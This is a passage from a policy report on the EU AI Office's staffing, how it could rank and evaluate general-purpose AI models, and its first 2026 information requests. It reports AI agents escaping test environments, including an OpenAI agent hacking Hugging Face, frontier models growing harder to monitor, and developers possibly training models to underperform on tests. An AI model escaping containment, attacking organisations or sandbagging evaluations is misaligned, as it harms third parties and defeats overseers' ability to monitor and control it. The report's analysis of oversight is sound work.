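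In early 2024, the Commission told member states that the Office would need about 100 people, 20 transferred from within the Commission and 80 from outside it, according to meeting minutes reported by Euronews (2024). By May, the Commission had announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it started work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024).

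The AI Office took much longer than that to reach 140 staff. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the AI Act, counted only about 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). A year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* put the team at more than 100. Transformer reported more than 125 in autumn 2025, with plans to recruit another 35 by the end of the year.

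Pisonero Hernández reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later gave a figure of more than 140 staff in a written reply to a member of the European Parliament. In August 2026, *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, cited a Commission official who put the total at about 145. The Office had thus taken about two years to reach the size the Commission announced for its first day, and it was still about 15 people short of the 160 it had planned for the end of 2025.

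The safety unit is much smaller. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave it 36 staff on 28 July 2026, and tportal gave 37 at about the same time. Dagens PS cites an estimate of about 35 by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet, but his figure covers people across the Office who supervise the most powerful models. Virkkunen's reply, which predates all of these, gives "over 40". Most recently, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relayed a figure of about 40 from the New York Times. Staff arrivals and departures or different ways of counting temporary staff could explain these small differences. A range of 36 to 40 is precise enough for planning.

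Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71. If 36 or 37 belong to the safety unit, the compliance unit has about 35. The other half of the Office's staff work in the remaining four units or for its leadership.

Reports of extra posts are harder to reconcile. On 31 July 2026, AP reported that the EU was expanding the Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract posts in the two units and expected about 40 more positions to open there during 2027. The 38 and the 40 are probably mostly the same posts. If 38 new people had already started work, staff totals should have jumped, but the Office still had about 145 staff in August and the safety unit about 40 in late September.

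*EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an earlier plan to hire 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox. The posts advertised in 2026 may be part of that plan, so adding 53, 38 and 40 could count some jobs two or three times.

### Whether the present staff could do the work

The safety unit has 36 to 40 people, about as many as the smallest staffing plan in the table requires, including that plan's 15 people in fixed functions. The numbers match only if everyone in the unit carries out or supports evaluations, which is unlikely because the unit also has other work. Its head, Matthieu Delescluse, has said that it is already in talks with most providers of the most advanced models, according to tportal.

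Reversing the formula gives the number of evaluations that a unit of this size can complete. Take a year with 32 new models, as the forecast has for 2026, and a unit of 36 people:

| Share of the unit working on evaluations and reviews | Full evaluations | Desk reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One third (12 people) | 6 | 26 |
| Half (18 people) | 11 | 21 |
| Two thirds (24 people) | 15 | 17 |

The unit could therefore cover the 15 or so models near the frontier only if an evaluation takes 60 person-weeks and about two-thirds of the staff do little else. If an evaluation takes 120 person-weeks, half the staff could complete only five.

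The outlook for the end of 2027 is better. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, more than any plan in the first table requires except the most demanding. But not all of them will be free to work on models, because the compliance unit also deals with the rest of the AI Act. The Office's new responsibility for AI systems will take up more of the unit's time as the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

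### Proposals for 160 and 200 staff

Outside estimates of what the Office needs are well above the 40 people in the cheapest plan. Voss wanted the safety and compliance units to have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. He argued that supervising the most advanced models takes expertise in every systemic risk, in market developments and in law, and that the regulator has to move as fast as the technology. He also complained that the 80 extra staff promised in December 2023 for the AI Act seemed to have been spread across the whole Office, including units that work on international coordination and AI for societal good.

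Voss seems to have based his target on a comparison with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Virkkunen had promised that this team would reach 200 people by the end of 2025, and Voss asked for "the same ambition" for AI. He did not calculate the target from tasks and hours.

Pour Demain, a non-profit working on European AI policy, proposed at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Christoph reports that Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but he does not explain how it arrived at 160. Dagens PS also suggests that the work will probably take more than 150 people, but gives no calculation either. The Office had itself planned to reach 160 staff in 2025, but that figure covered all six of its units.

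The formula can at least show which assumptions would give a figure of 160 staff. Kumar and Manning's forecast stops at 2028, but if the yearly number of new models keeps rising by about eight, it will reach about 64 in 2030. Fully evaluating 15 of them and desk-reviewing the rest would take 26 people, or 41 including fixed functions. The Office would need 160 people if each of those 15 evaluations took nearly 400 person-weeks, or if it fully evaluated all 64 models and spent about 95 person-weeks on each.

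Pour Demain may not have either in mind. A supervisory staff of 160 could include many people who never test a model, such as lawyers preparing cases, analysts handling incidents and complaints, and staff who deal with the hundreds of smaller models. That work could easily require more people than the evaluations do. A proposal for 160 or 200 staff would be easier to assess if its supporters said how many they want for each task.

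### Comparisons with other bodies

Critics of the AI Office's staffing often point to the UK's AISI. According to Transformer, AISI said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. Comparing that 250 with the AI Office's 145 is misleading. The comparison makes the Office look stronger than it is, because most of its staff do not work on advanced models. It also counts the 160 or so AISI employees who are not technical staff.

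The better comparison is between AISI's 90 technical staff and the safety unit's technical staff. According to Virkkunen's reply, the latter are a majority of the unit's more than 40 people, so they number between about 20 and 40, and AISI has between two and four times as many. Voss's claim in 2024 that the UK had "five times the capacity" compared all of AISI's staff, then more than 150, with the 30 people implementing the AI Act.

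Even the narrower comparison is weak evidence of how many people the AI Office needs. AISI has no law to enforce, so it can put more of its people on research and testing. The same difference would affect any comparison with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The Digital Services Act team is legally closer to the AI Office, since it belongs to the Commission and can bring cases against large companies. Christoph points out that it had a larger staff than the AI Office and years of experience enforcing EU competition law. The team's target of 200 staff is evidence of what the Commission was willing to provide for enforcing a major digital law, but weaker evidence of what AI supervision requires, because supervising a platform involves different work from testing a new model for dangerous capabilities.

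The Office's scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Politis. They are advisers with other jobs, so counting each as a full-time member of staff would overstate the Office's capacity. If each gave the Office ten working days a year, the panel would supply 120 person-weeks, the equivalent of about three full-time staff.

### The case against simply adding staff

One objection to a much larger staff is that the Office would spend public money repeating tests that the AI Act already requires developers to run on their own models. Most models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will be well behind the frontier, so a full evaluation of each may be out of proportion to the risk, particularly if the Office has already tested a more capable model from the same company.

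Experience with the Digital Services Act gives this objection some support. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. According to Christoph, none of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed their approach once they saw the Commission use its powers. If AI developers react the same way, a few well-chosen cases could influence many more models than the Office examines. That would only work if developers believed the Office could complete a case, and Christoph considers the Office significantly under-resourced.

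More staff would also not help where the obstacle is the law or the Office's procedures. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Uuk, The New York Times described the incident as a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Voss has since criticised the Commission's working methods as unsuited to such fast-changing developments. Adding staff to prepare decisions would not speed up a slow procedure for approving them.

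A larger staff can also ask developers more questions, and every question the Office asks creates work for them. Mätzler, whose law firm advises companies on EU rules, observes that the first "Simple request for information" was more complicated than its title suggested. Large developers have departments to handle such requests, but a small company may have to take engineers off other work. Fears about Europe's competitiveness have already slowed the Act's implementation, according to the New York Times report.

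But a shortage of staff can also make supervision more burdensome. Officials who don't know the technology may ask a developer for everything when one test result would do. Delays also hurt developers, since a model's status can remain uncertain until somebody reads its file. The burden on companies is therefore a much stronger reason to be careful about what additional staff do than to keep the Office small.

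The most practical objection is that the Commission could not hire so many experts quickly, even with the money. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small, so more posts would not necessarily bring in more people. Voss's December 2024 target of 200 within a year would have meant more than doubling the whole Office and putting all the new staff into two units.

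A government with few specialists can try to get more out of them by bringing them together. Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* describes how Poland planned a single authority, KRiBSI, to enforce the AI Act, instead of spreading experts across several regulators. The same argument appears in writing on financial supervision, where public bodies also cannot match private salaries. The plan gives the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators seats in the authority to avoid losing knowledge of particular industries. Budget pressure then led the government to place KRiBSI's operational staff inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

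The AI Act already does something similar for general-purpose models by making the AI Office their only supervisor, so 27 countries don't each have to find their own evaluators. The Office can also borrow expertise from other EU bodies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Office's parent department in the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández. Borrowing works best for occasional needs. If every evaluation of a frontier model required a cybersecurity expert for ten weeks, 15 evaluations a year would take between three and four experts away from ENISA full-time.

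## Deciding which models to evaluate first

If 18 of the safety unit's staff, or about half, did casework and a full evaluation took 60 person-weeks, the unit could fully evaluate about 11 of the 32 new models forecast for 2026. It could do only desk reviews of the other 21. The choice of models matters because time spent fully evaluating a fairly harmless model could have been spent on a dangerous one.

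Doctors in a crowded emergency department have the same problem. They take a quick look at everyone, then treat patients in order of need, which they call triage. For an AI regulator, triage could have five steps:

1. List every model above the compute threshold.
2. Add models below the threshold that seem unusually capable or that very many people use.
3. Rank the models by how much harm each could do and by how much an evaluation would reveal.
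4. Give each model a depth of scrutiny, from a desk review to a full evaluation, until the available staff time runs out.
5. Set a date for looking at each model again, and decide in advance which events would bring that date forward.

The AI Act has rules for the first two steps. The ranking, the depth and most of the timing are up to the Office.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models to evaluate first, largely because a regulator can get the figure cheaply and before the model exists. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data.

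Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer that wants its model to look harmless can train it to do badly on a particular test without losing much real ability, but cutting training compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model. The filter spares most small companies because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26, in 2024 prices and excluding staff and experiments.

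EU law already uses simple filters of this kind. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates. Having that many users is a reason to check a platform for harm, even though it doesn't show that the platform is harmful.

The case against compute is that its link to risk is indirect. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, a lower error tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier. None of these links is exact. Suppose that each had a correlation of 0.8, which would be strong, and that the errors in each link were independent. The correlation between compute and risk would then be:

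0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Compute would account for only about a quarter (0.51 squared) of the differences in risk between models. The 0.8 is an assumed value that illustrates how quickly the connection weakens. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and power companies can withstand an attack.

For this reason, Heim and Koessler warn against using compute alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take. They would use compute to decide which developers must notify the regulator and test their models, then use the test results to decide on safety measures.

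Their argument also suggests that compute is much more useful for the first step of triage than for the third. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP is almost certainly less capable than one trained with 10^26, so regulators can safely use compute to remove thousands of small models from the list. Most of the remaining models are within a factor of 100 of one another in training compute, and differences in data, algorithms and later training can easily outweigh a gap of that size.

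"Effective compute" adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in algorithms, so a model trained with a method twice as efficient counts as having used twice the compute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it yet, since researchers don't agree on how to measure it and outsiders would need details that developers keep secret.

### Models that compute ranks wrongly

Epoch AI says that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. Both models probably exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But a regulator that ranked models by compute would examine GPT-4.5 first, even though it is older and generally weaker. Results on a fixed set of capability tests would correct the order, and developers have many of these results before release.

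Reinforcement learning and other training after the main run can cause errors of this kind. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, this later training typically used about 1% as much compute as the main run, and they recommended leaving it out of the count. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had used about 20% of R1's compute for this training, and admitted that they would not have predicted this shift.

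Counting the extra compute can still greatly understate how much a model has improved. According to research that Heim and Koessler cite, changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 1 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, while its recorded compute might rise by only a fifth. The regulator would notice the improvement if it repeated the same tests after each major update.

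Reasoning models such as o1 also improve when they use more compute to answer. The training figure doesn't include this inference compute, and a test that cuts the model off early will miss its benefit. Evaluators can run the same tasks with several compute budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget available, the model can probably do more than they have seen.

Distilled models are harder to place because their compute figure depends on the counting rules. In distillation, a large "teacher" model helps to train a smaller "student". Take a student with 40 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens:

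6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is well below the threshold. Suppose, though, that a teacher with 400 billion parameters reads the same text and supplies its own probabilities for each next token. The teacher needs about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's compute in this case, so the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the student would be in scope. If the teacher had instead generated the 15 trillion tokens in advance, as ordinary text that any model could train on, Erben and colleagues would not count its compute, and the student would be out of scope at 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. They acknowledge that Recital 111 of the Act lists generating such synthetic data among the activities that count.

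To find distilled models, the Office should look for models that do much better on tests than their reported compute would suggest, rather than rely on this accounting. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating such models. The Office can also ask developers which other models they used in training.

How a developer releases a model matters because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. An open-weight model several months behind the frontier may have used a tenth of the compute of the largest closed model and still be capable enough to help with a serious cyberattack. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault or shut off access, but nobody can recall every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The useful signals are therefore the planned form of release and, later, the number of downloads. Considering them has a legal basis, since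 according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, thresholds and tests could take into account how a developer will put the model on the market and how many users it may affect.

Compute is also a poor guide to how many people use a model. A fairly ordinary chatbot can affect society if tens of millions of people ask it for medical or political advice. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that proposes using the number of users, or "reach", as a key indicator. Reach is less useful for triage before a model's release, when regulators can only guess it from the developer's earlier products.

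### How the law handles these exceptions

The AI Act identifies models with systemic risk by more than their training compute. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's edition, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models, and benchmarks and other suitable tools can be used to show that a model has these capabilities.

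For a designation, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As Heim and Koessler list them, they are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality and amount of training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the model's capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users
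- the number of registered end users

The list covers most of the hard cases. The Commission could use the capabilities criterion for a distilled model and the two criteria on users for a popular chatbot. The list has no separate criterion for open weights, but the Commission can update the annex by delegated act. The threshold of 10,000 business users seems low for a model from a large company, so that presumption will probably do little to distinguish one leading developer's models from another's.

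Before the Office could investigate the systemic risks of a model below the threshold, the Office would have to show that the model has high-impact capabilities or get the Commission to designate it. This makes the second step of triage slower than the first, particularly as the Commission has reportedly put off work on the designation criteria.

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, a developer can argue in its notification that a model poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Heim and Koessler welcome this right to object because it corrects for the compute threshold, which is a crude filter. But the developer may have to notify the Office before training has finished, when it has no test results to support its case. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could compare the planned model with existing ones. They also propose that developers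 notify the Office when they allocate the compute, when training ends, and when the model is final. The Office could update its ranking at the same three points.

### Whether to raise the threshold

The Commission must keep the compute threshold up to date, which could mean raising or lowering it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Two reasons to raise it are that society may learn to cope with models that once seemed dangerous, and that a regulator can examine only a limited number of models.

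Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that the current one captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the change would cut the number of models in scope at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. Heim and Koessler give a legal reason for raising the threshold as the frontier advances. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models, and the most advanced models of 2024 will soon be surpassed. Heim also co-wrote the paper by Erben and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

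For later changes, Erben and colleagues consider three methods:

- The threshold could follow the largest known model automatically, although this would give the leading developers a reason to time their announcements.
- The regulator could review it at fixed intervals. With compute growing at least fourfold a year, a threshold set for six months would have to allow for a doubling in that time.
- A permanent expert body could keep it under constant review.

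The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, while its main text leans towards a permanent body of experts. The two would work well together, with reviews on fixed dates and experts who can call for an earlier one.

The study is part of a wider project on classification, for which the Joint Research Centre (2025) published six studies from a group of outside experts who worked closely with the AI Office. Besides compute and reach, they cover how to tell whether a model is general-purpose, when a modified model counts as a new one, how to identify high-impact capabilities, and whether safety benchmarks can help to assess systemic risk. The studies give the Commission much of what it would need for a broader test, but they are the experts' views and do not bind it. There seems to have been no public proposal to change the threshold by early October 2026.

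Raising the threshold would cut the Office's work by a smaller share than it cuts the number of models. In the staffing example for 2028, desk reviews of the 33 models further from the frontier occupy only about three people. Even if a higher threshold removed all 33, the Office would save about three posts out of 40, plus some work on incident reports and complaints.

If the threshold were raised, developers of models that fell below it would no longer have to assess systemic risks or report serious incidents to the Office. If the Office instead gives a model low priority for evaluation, these duties stay in place, and it can move the model up the list when something changes. That makes ranking the safer way to deal with a shortage of staff. The better argument for a higher threshold is the burden on developers of older models, who must meet the same duties as developers of frontier models.

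### Choosing developers instead of models

The Office could also choose which companies to examine first, then choose among their models. A few companies make most of the largest models, so evaluators could reuse much of what they learn about a company's safety procedures and security systems when they evaluate its other models.

Selecting developers also avoids some arguments about what counts as a new model. If a company updates its main product every few weeks, the Office could spend months deciding which version to test. It would be simpler to agree to evaluate each leading developer's most capable model once or twice a year, with a shorter check after major updates.

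The disadvantage is that the Office would be slow to notice newcomers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, according to Erben and colleagues, while other companies were planning clusters of more than 100,000. A list of the companies with the most hardware could easily have missed DeepSeek. Leading developers also make small, harmless models that don't deserve attention just because of who made them.

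Legally, the Office also can't simply evaluate a company, because the Act's duties on systemic risk and the Office's power of evaluation apply to particular models. But it can organise its work by company. It could assign a small team to each of the five or six leading developers and keep a fixed part of its time, perhaps a quarter, for models from everyone else. With 11 full evaluations a year, that would leave two or three for newcomers, open-weight models and models that the Commission has designated.

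### A scoring example

To rank models, the Office needs to estimate what it would gain from evaluating each one:

value of an evaluation = harm at stake × chance that the evaluation prevents it

Suppose one model could do five times as much damage as another, but the Office tested an almost identical version of it a few months ago. A new evaluation might have a 2% chance of preventing the harm. For the less dangerous model, which nobody outside the company has tested, the chance might be 20%. Counting the smaller harm as 1, the expected benefit is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 for the more dangerous model and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for the less dangerous one, so the Office should evaluate the less dangerous model first.

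In practice, nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely. The Office could instead score each model from 1 to 5 on three points and multiply the scores:

- **Capability:** how much the model could contribute to serious harm.
- **Exposure:** how many people can use it, and how hard it would be to withdraw.
- **Information:** how likely an evaluation is to change what the Office or the developer does.

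Multiplying the scores makes sense because a very low score on any of the three makes an evaluation much less useful. The table applies the method to five invented models, listed in order of training compute.

| Model | Training compute | What the Office knows | Capability × exposure × information | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | A minor update of a model that the Office evaluated four months ago | 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 | 5 |
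| Birch | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | A new reasoning model with a large jump in hacking tests | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 | 1 |
| Cedar | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | An older chatbot model with tens of millions of users in the EU | 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 | 4 |
| Elm | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | An open-weight model, due for release in two months, with few published test results | 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 | 2 |
| Hazel | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | A distilled model that does surprisingly well in chemistry tests | 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 | 3 |

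If the Office had time for two full evaluations and ranked models by compute, it would choose Alder and Birch. It would learn very little from evaluating Alder, and Hazel would not be on the list because it is below the threshold. If the Office used the scores instead, it would choose Birch and Elm. It could then give Hazel a short test limited to chemistry, ask Cedar's developer how it monitors effects on users, and check only what has changed in Alder.

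Elm's rank depends on whether the Office can evaluate it before release. An evaluation by then could lead the developer to add safeguards or keep the weights private. Once people have downloaded the model, the Office can do much less, so the information score might fall from 4 to 2 and the total to 30, below Hazel's. The Office would probably need the developer's cooperation to test Elm in time, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

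The scores are rough, and small changes can alter the ranking. If a second scorer gave Hazel a 4 for capability, Hazel would tie with Elm at 60. If Alder's update allowed it to work unsupervised for much longer, an information score of 3 would move it from last place to third, with 48. The Office should therefore treat close scores as ties. Two people could score each model separately, and where one point decides whether a model gets a full evaluation, they could run a few quick tests before choosing.

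The Office should also write down the reasons for each score. A developer may ask why the Office picked its model instead of a competitor's, and the record makes it easier to find out later which scores were wrong.

### Which risks to look for

Even with an agreed ranking of models, people disagree about what the Office should concentrate on. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the AI-risk non-profit SaferAI, is the source of the estimate of 35 enforcement staff (Dagens PS gave her first name as Théophile). Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that she wants the Office to focus its limited resources on the few providers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. Touzet suggests the Office could start with cyber risks, but says it shouldn't neglect biological risks or loss of control just because there has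 been no visible warning.

In comments to Dagens PS, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. She wants it to consider the whole range of risks instead of basing its priorities on headlines.

The two positions are partly compatible, because Touzet mainly discusses which companies to examine and Lazaro Cabrera which risks to examine them for. The Office could examine five developers and test for a wide range of harms. The Act supports a broad view of risk, since its definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole.

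When time is short, the Office has to choose between testing for more risks in each evaluation and evaluating more models. In the staffing example, a full evaluation takes 60 person-weeks, including ten for each of four threats. Adding ten person-weeks on fundamental rights would raise the total to 70, and the 900 person-weeks that are enough for 15 evaluations would then be enough for fewer than 13. The 38 extra posts that the Commission has proposed depend on the EU's 2027 budget, according to Soares, so the Office can't count on them to avoid the choice.

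Touzet's priority makes more sense for full evaluations. A model that can carry out cyberattacks or help to make a biological weapon could cause great damage quickly, and only expert testing is likely to reveal that ability beforehand. Many of the harms that concern rights groups depend more on how a company uses a model. Heim and Koessler make this point about discrimination in hiring, education and public services, and argue that the law should deal with it mainly through rules on those uses. Investigators may learn more about such harms from complaints and data on real users than from testing a new model in a laboratory.

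That is still a reason to give these harms dedicated staff. If the Office counts only full evaluations as serious work, it will tend to overlook risks that those evaluations often miss. It could also vary the tests from model to model. Birch needs a thorough cyber evaluation, while manipulation and bad advice are more important for Cedar, which has millions of users.

### How a ranking goes wrong

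The information behind a ranking goes out of date, because developers can update a model several times after the Office has scored it. Heim and Koessler suggest testing improved versions periodically, and again when they amount to a new family of models, because repeating the full evaluation after every small change would be impractical. The Office could rescore every model on its list twice a year, and sooner after events such as a large rise in test scores, a serious incident, a qualified alert or the release of a model's weights.

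Dramatic news can also lead the Office to set its ranking aside. Dagens PS mentions two recent examples: US export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model, prompted by concern about its cyber capabilities, and the OpenAI agent that broke into another AI company during a test. Both are relevant evidence that a regulator should not ignore, but if every incident takes over the whole programme, the Office will always be examining the most recent problem. It could reserve a share of its time for incidents, say a fifth, and require the head of the unit to approve anything beyond that in writing.

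Reserving a few evaluations for models chosen at random would help show what the ranking misses, and no developer could be sure of avoiding a full evaluation. But if the Office tested five randomly chosen low-ranked models and found nothing serious, the true share with a serious problem could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take years of random tests to show that the low-ranked models were safe, though one bad result would be enough to show that the scoring needed work.

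Finally, developers may try to stay below a threshold. Heim and Koessler are fairly unconcerned about this, since a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a less capable model, which is arguably what the regulator wants. Their argument is weaker where the counting rules let developers exclude some of the compute they use. Erben and colleagues propose letting developers leave out minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total, so a developer could report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP when the real total was almost 1.2 × 10^25.

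Combining models creates a larger gap. If a developer merged ten models that had each used 10^25 FLOP, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest model's compute, not the total of 10^26. They accept that a developer could hide compute this way, but have seen no evidence that it would become common.

They recommend checking the figures by having developers calculate their compute twice, once from the number of chips and hours and once from the size of the model and its training text. In the 23 cases they compared, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a much larger gap would be a reason to ask questions. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and a comparison of each model's test results with its reported compute. That comparison will catch only large discrepancies, since compute estimates based on test scores are typically off by a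 factor of about two. A developer could also deliberately make its model do badly on the tests. For a model that reports just under 10^25 FLOP, the Office would do better to ignore the threshold and score the model like any other.

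## Carrying out evaluations with a small team and outside help

Once the AI Office has ranked the models, it must decide how closely to examine each one. The easiest method is to read what the developer has written about the model, and the most demanding is to test the model on tasks the developer has never seen. A small team will usually have to stop at the easiest method that can answer its question, so it needs to know what each method misses.

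### Five depths of scrutiny

A desk review starts with the Safety and Security Model Report that developers prepare under the Code of Practice. Christoph (2026) writes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the report covers the evaluation methods, the conditions under which testers attacked the model, the assessment of systemic risks and the procedures for reporting incidents. A reviewer can check whether the developer tested for the right risks and whether its conclusions follow from its results.

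This takes more than careful reading. Suppose a report says that a model failed all 20 attempts at a difficult hacking task. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail 20 times in a row about once in 20 cases:

0.86^20 ≈ 0.05

The result therefore can't rule out a success rate of 14%, which is alarming if an attacker can try hundreds of times. The developer would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to rule out a rate above 1%. A reviewer can spot this weakness from the report alone, but can't tell whether the developer left out a worse result.

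A request for information can fill such gaps. The Office could ask for the records of the 20 failed attempts, which might show that the model failed because its tools were broken. The threat of a fine gives the developer a reason to answer truthfully. However, the Office gets only what it thinks to ask for, and the developer can't report what it doesn't know about its own model.

Christoph explains that in a structured dialogue, the Office questions the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access to the model. A conversation can answer in an afternoon questions that would take weeks by letter, and can show which parts of the model are worth testing. But the company decides whom to send and how much information to volunteer.

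In spring 2026, before it had formal powers, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer. At that point the UK's AISI was the only government body in Europe to have tested Mythos. Friendly talks work better when the regulator can compel access if they fail.

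The fourth option is to repeat some of the developer's own tests. This saves the Office from designing new ones and shows whether the reported figures are right. If the developer reports a success rate of 10% and the Office repeats 100 randomly chosen attempts, chance alone will usually give between 4 and 16 successes. A result of 25 would mean that the developer's figure is wrong or that the Office got better performance from the model, while a result of 13 would be little evidence of either. Repeating a test can't correct a bad design, though, and a developer may have trained the model on similar tasks.

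Independent testing avoids that problem because the Office or its experts write the tasks and keep them secret. The European Commission can demand the means to inspect and change a model's internal state during a conversation. It can also set a minimum connection speed, which matters because 300 long attempts over a slow connection could take weeks. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported these broad access powers when the rules were still a draft.

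Even with this method, a successful attempt proves that a model can do something, but a failed one may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. Independent testing also reveals little about how well the company watches its model once millions of people use it, so the Office needs records and incident reports to assess that.

### The first requests and what came of them

The AI Office began with requests for information, almost certainly sent on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Commissioner Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*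 (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

Sources differ on how many companies received the questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received questions about copyright and training data. According to Virkkunen, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright. Mondaq's figure is therefore probably the total for both groups.

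Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The Office did not write to every developer because, she explained, it had already been in close dialogue with some of them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). That was a sensible way to save work, provided the Office kept a written record of what those companies had told it.

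The word "simple" in the letters' title may have misled some recipients. Companies need not answer a "simple" request under the rules for AI systems, as Mondaq explains, but a developer of a general-purpose model risks a fine if it ignores one.

Along with its questions, the Office sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation, according to TVN24. This was efficient because if ten developers follow the same guidance, the Office can compare their next reports more easily and will need fewer follow-up questions.

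The Office needed much more time to analyse the replies than to send the questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 9 November, eleven weeks after the letters went out, Virkkunen said the Office was still analysing the replies. She also said it had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November.

The Office asked about the incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations, including the July breach of Hugging Face. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Another question was about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

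The Office had to ask because incident reports had not given it an overall picture. The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the two companies told the Commission about the July incidents before making them public. But Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

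If that is right, a second round of letters will only partly solve the problem, because a company that failed to notice an incident will leave it out of its total in good faith. To find such cases, the Office would have to examine the company's monitoring system. For example, it could ask the company to run a harmless agent that breaks a known rule, then see how long the company takes to notice.

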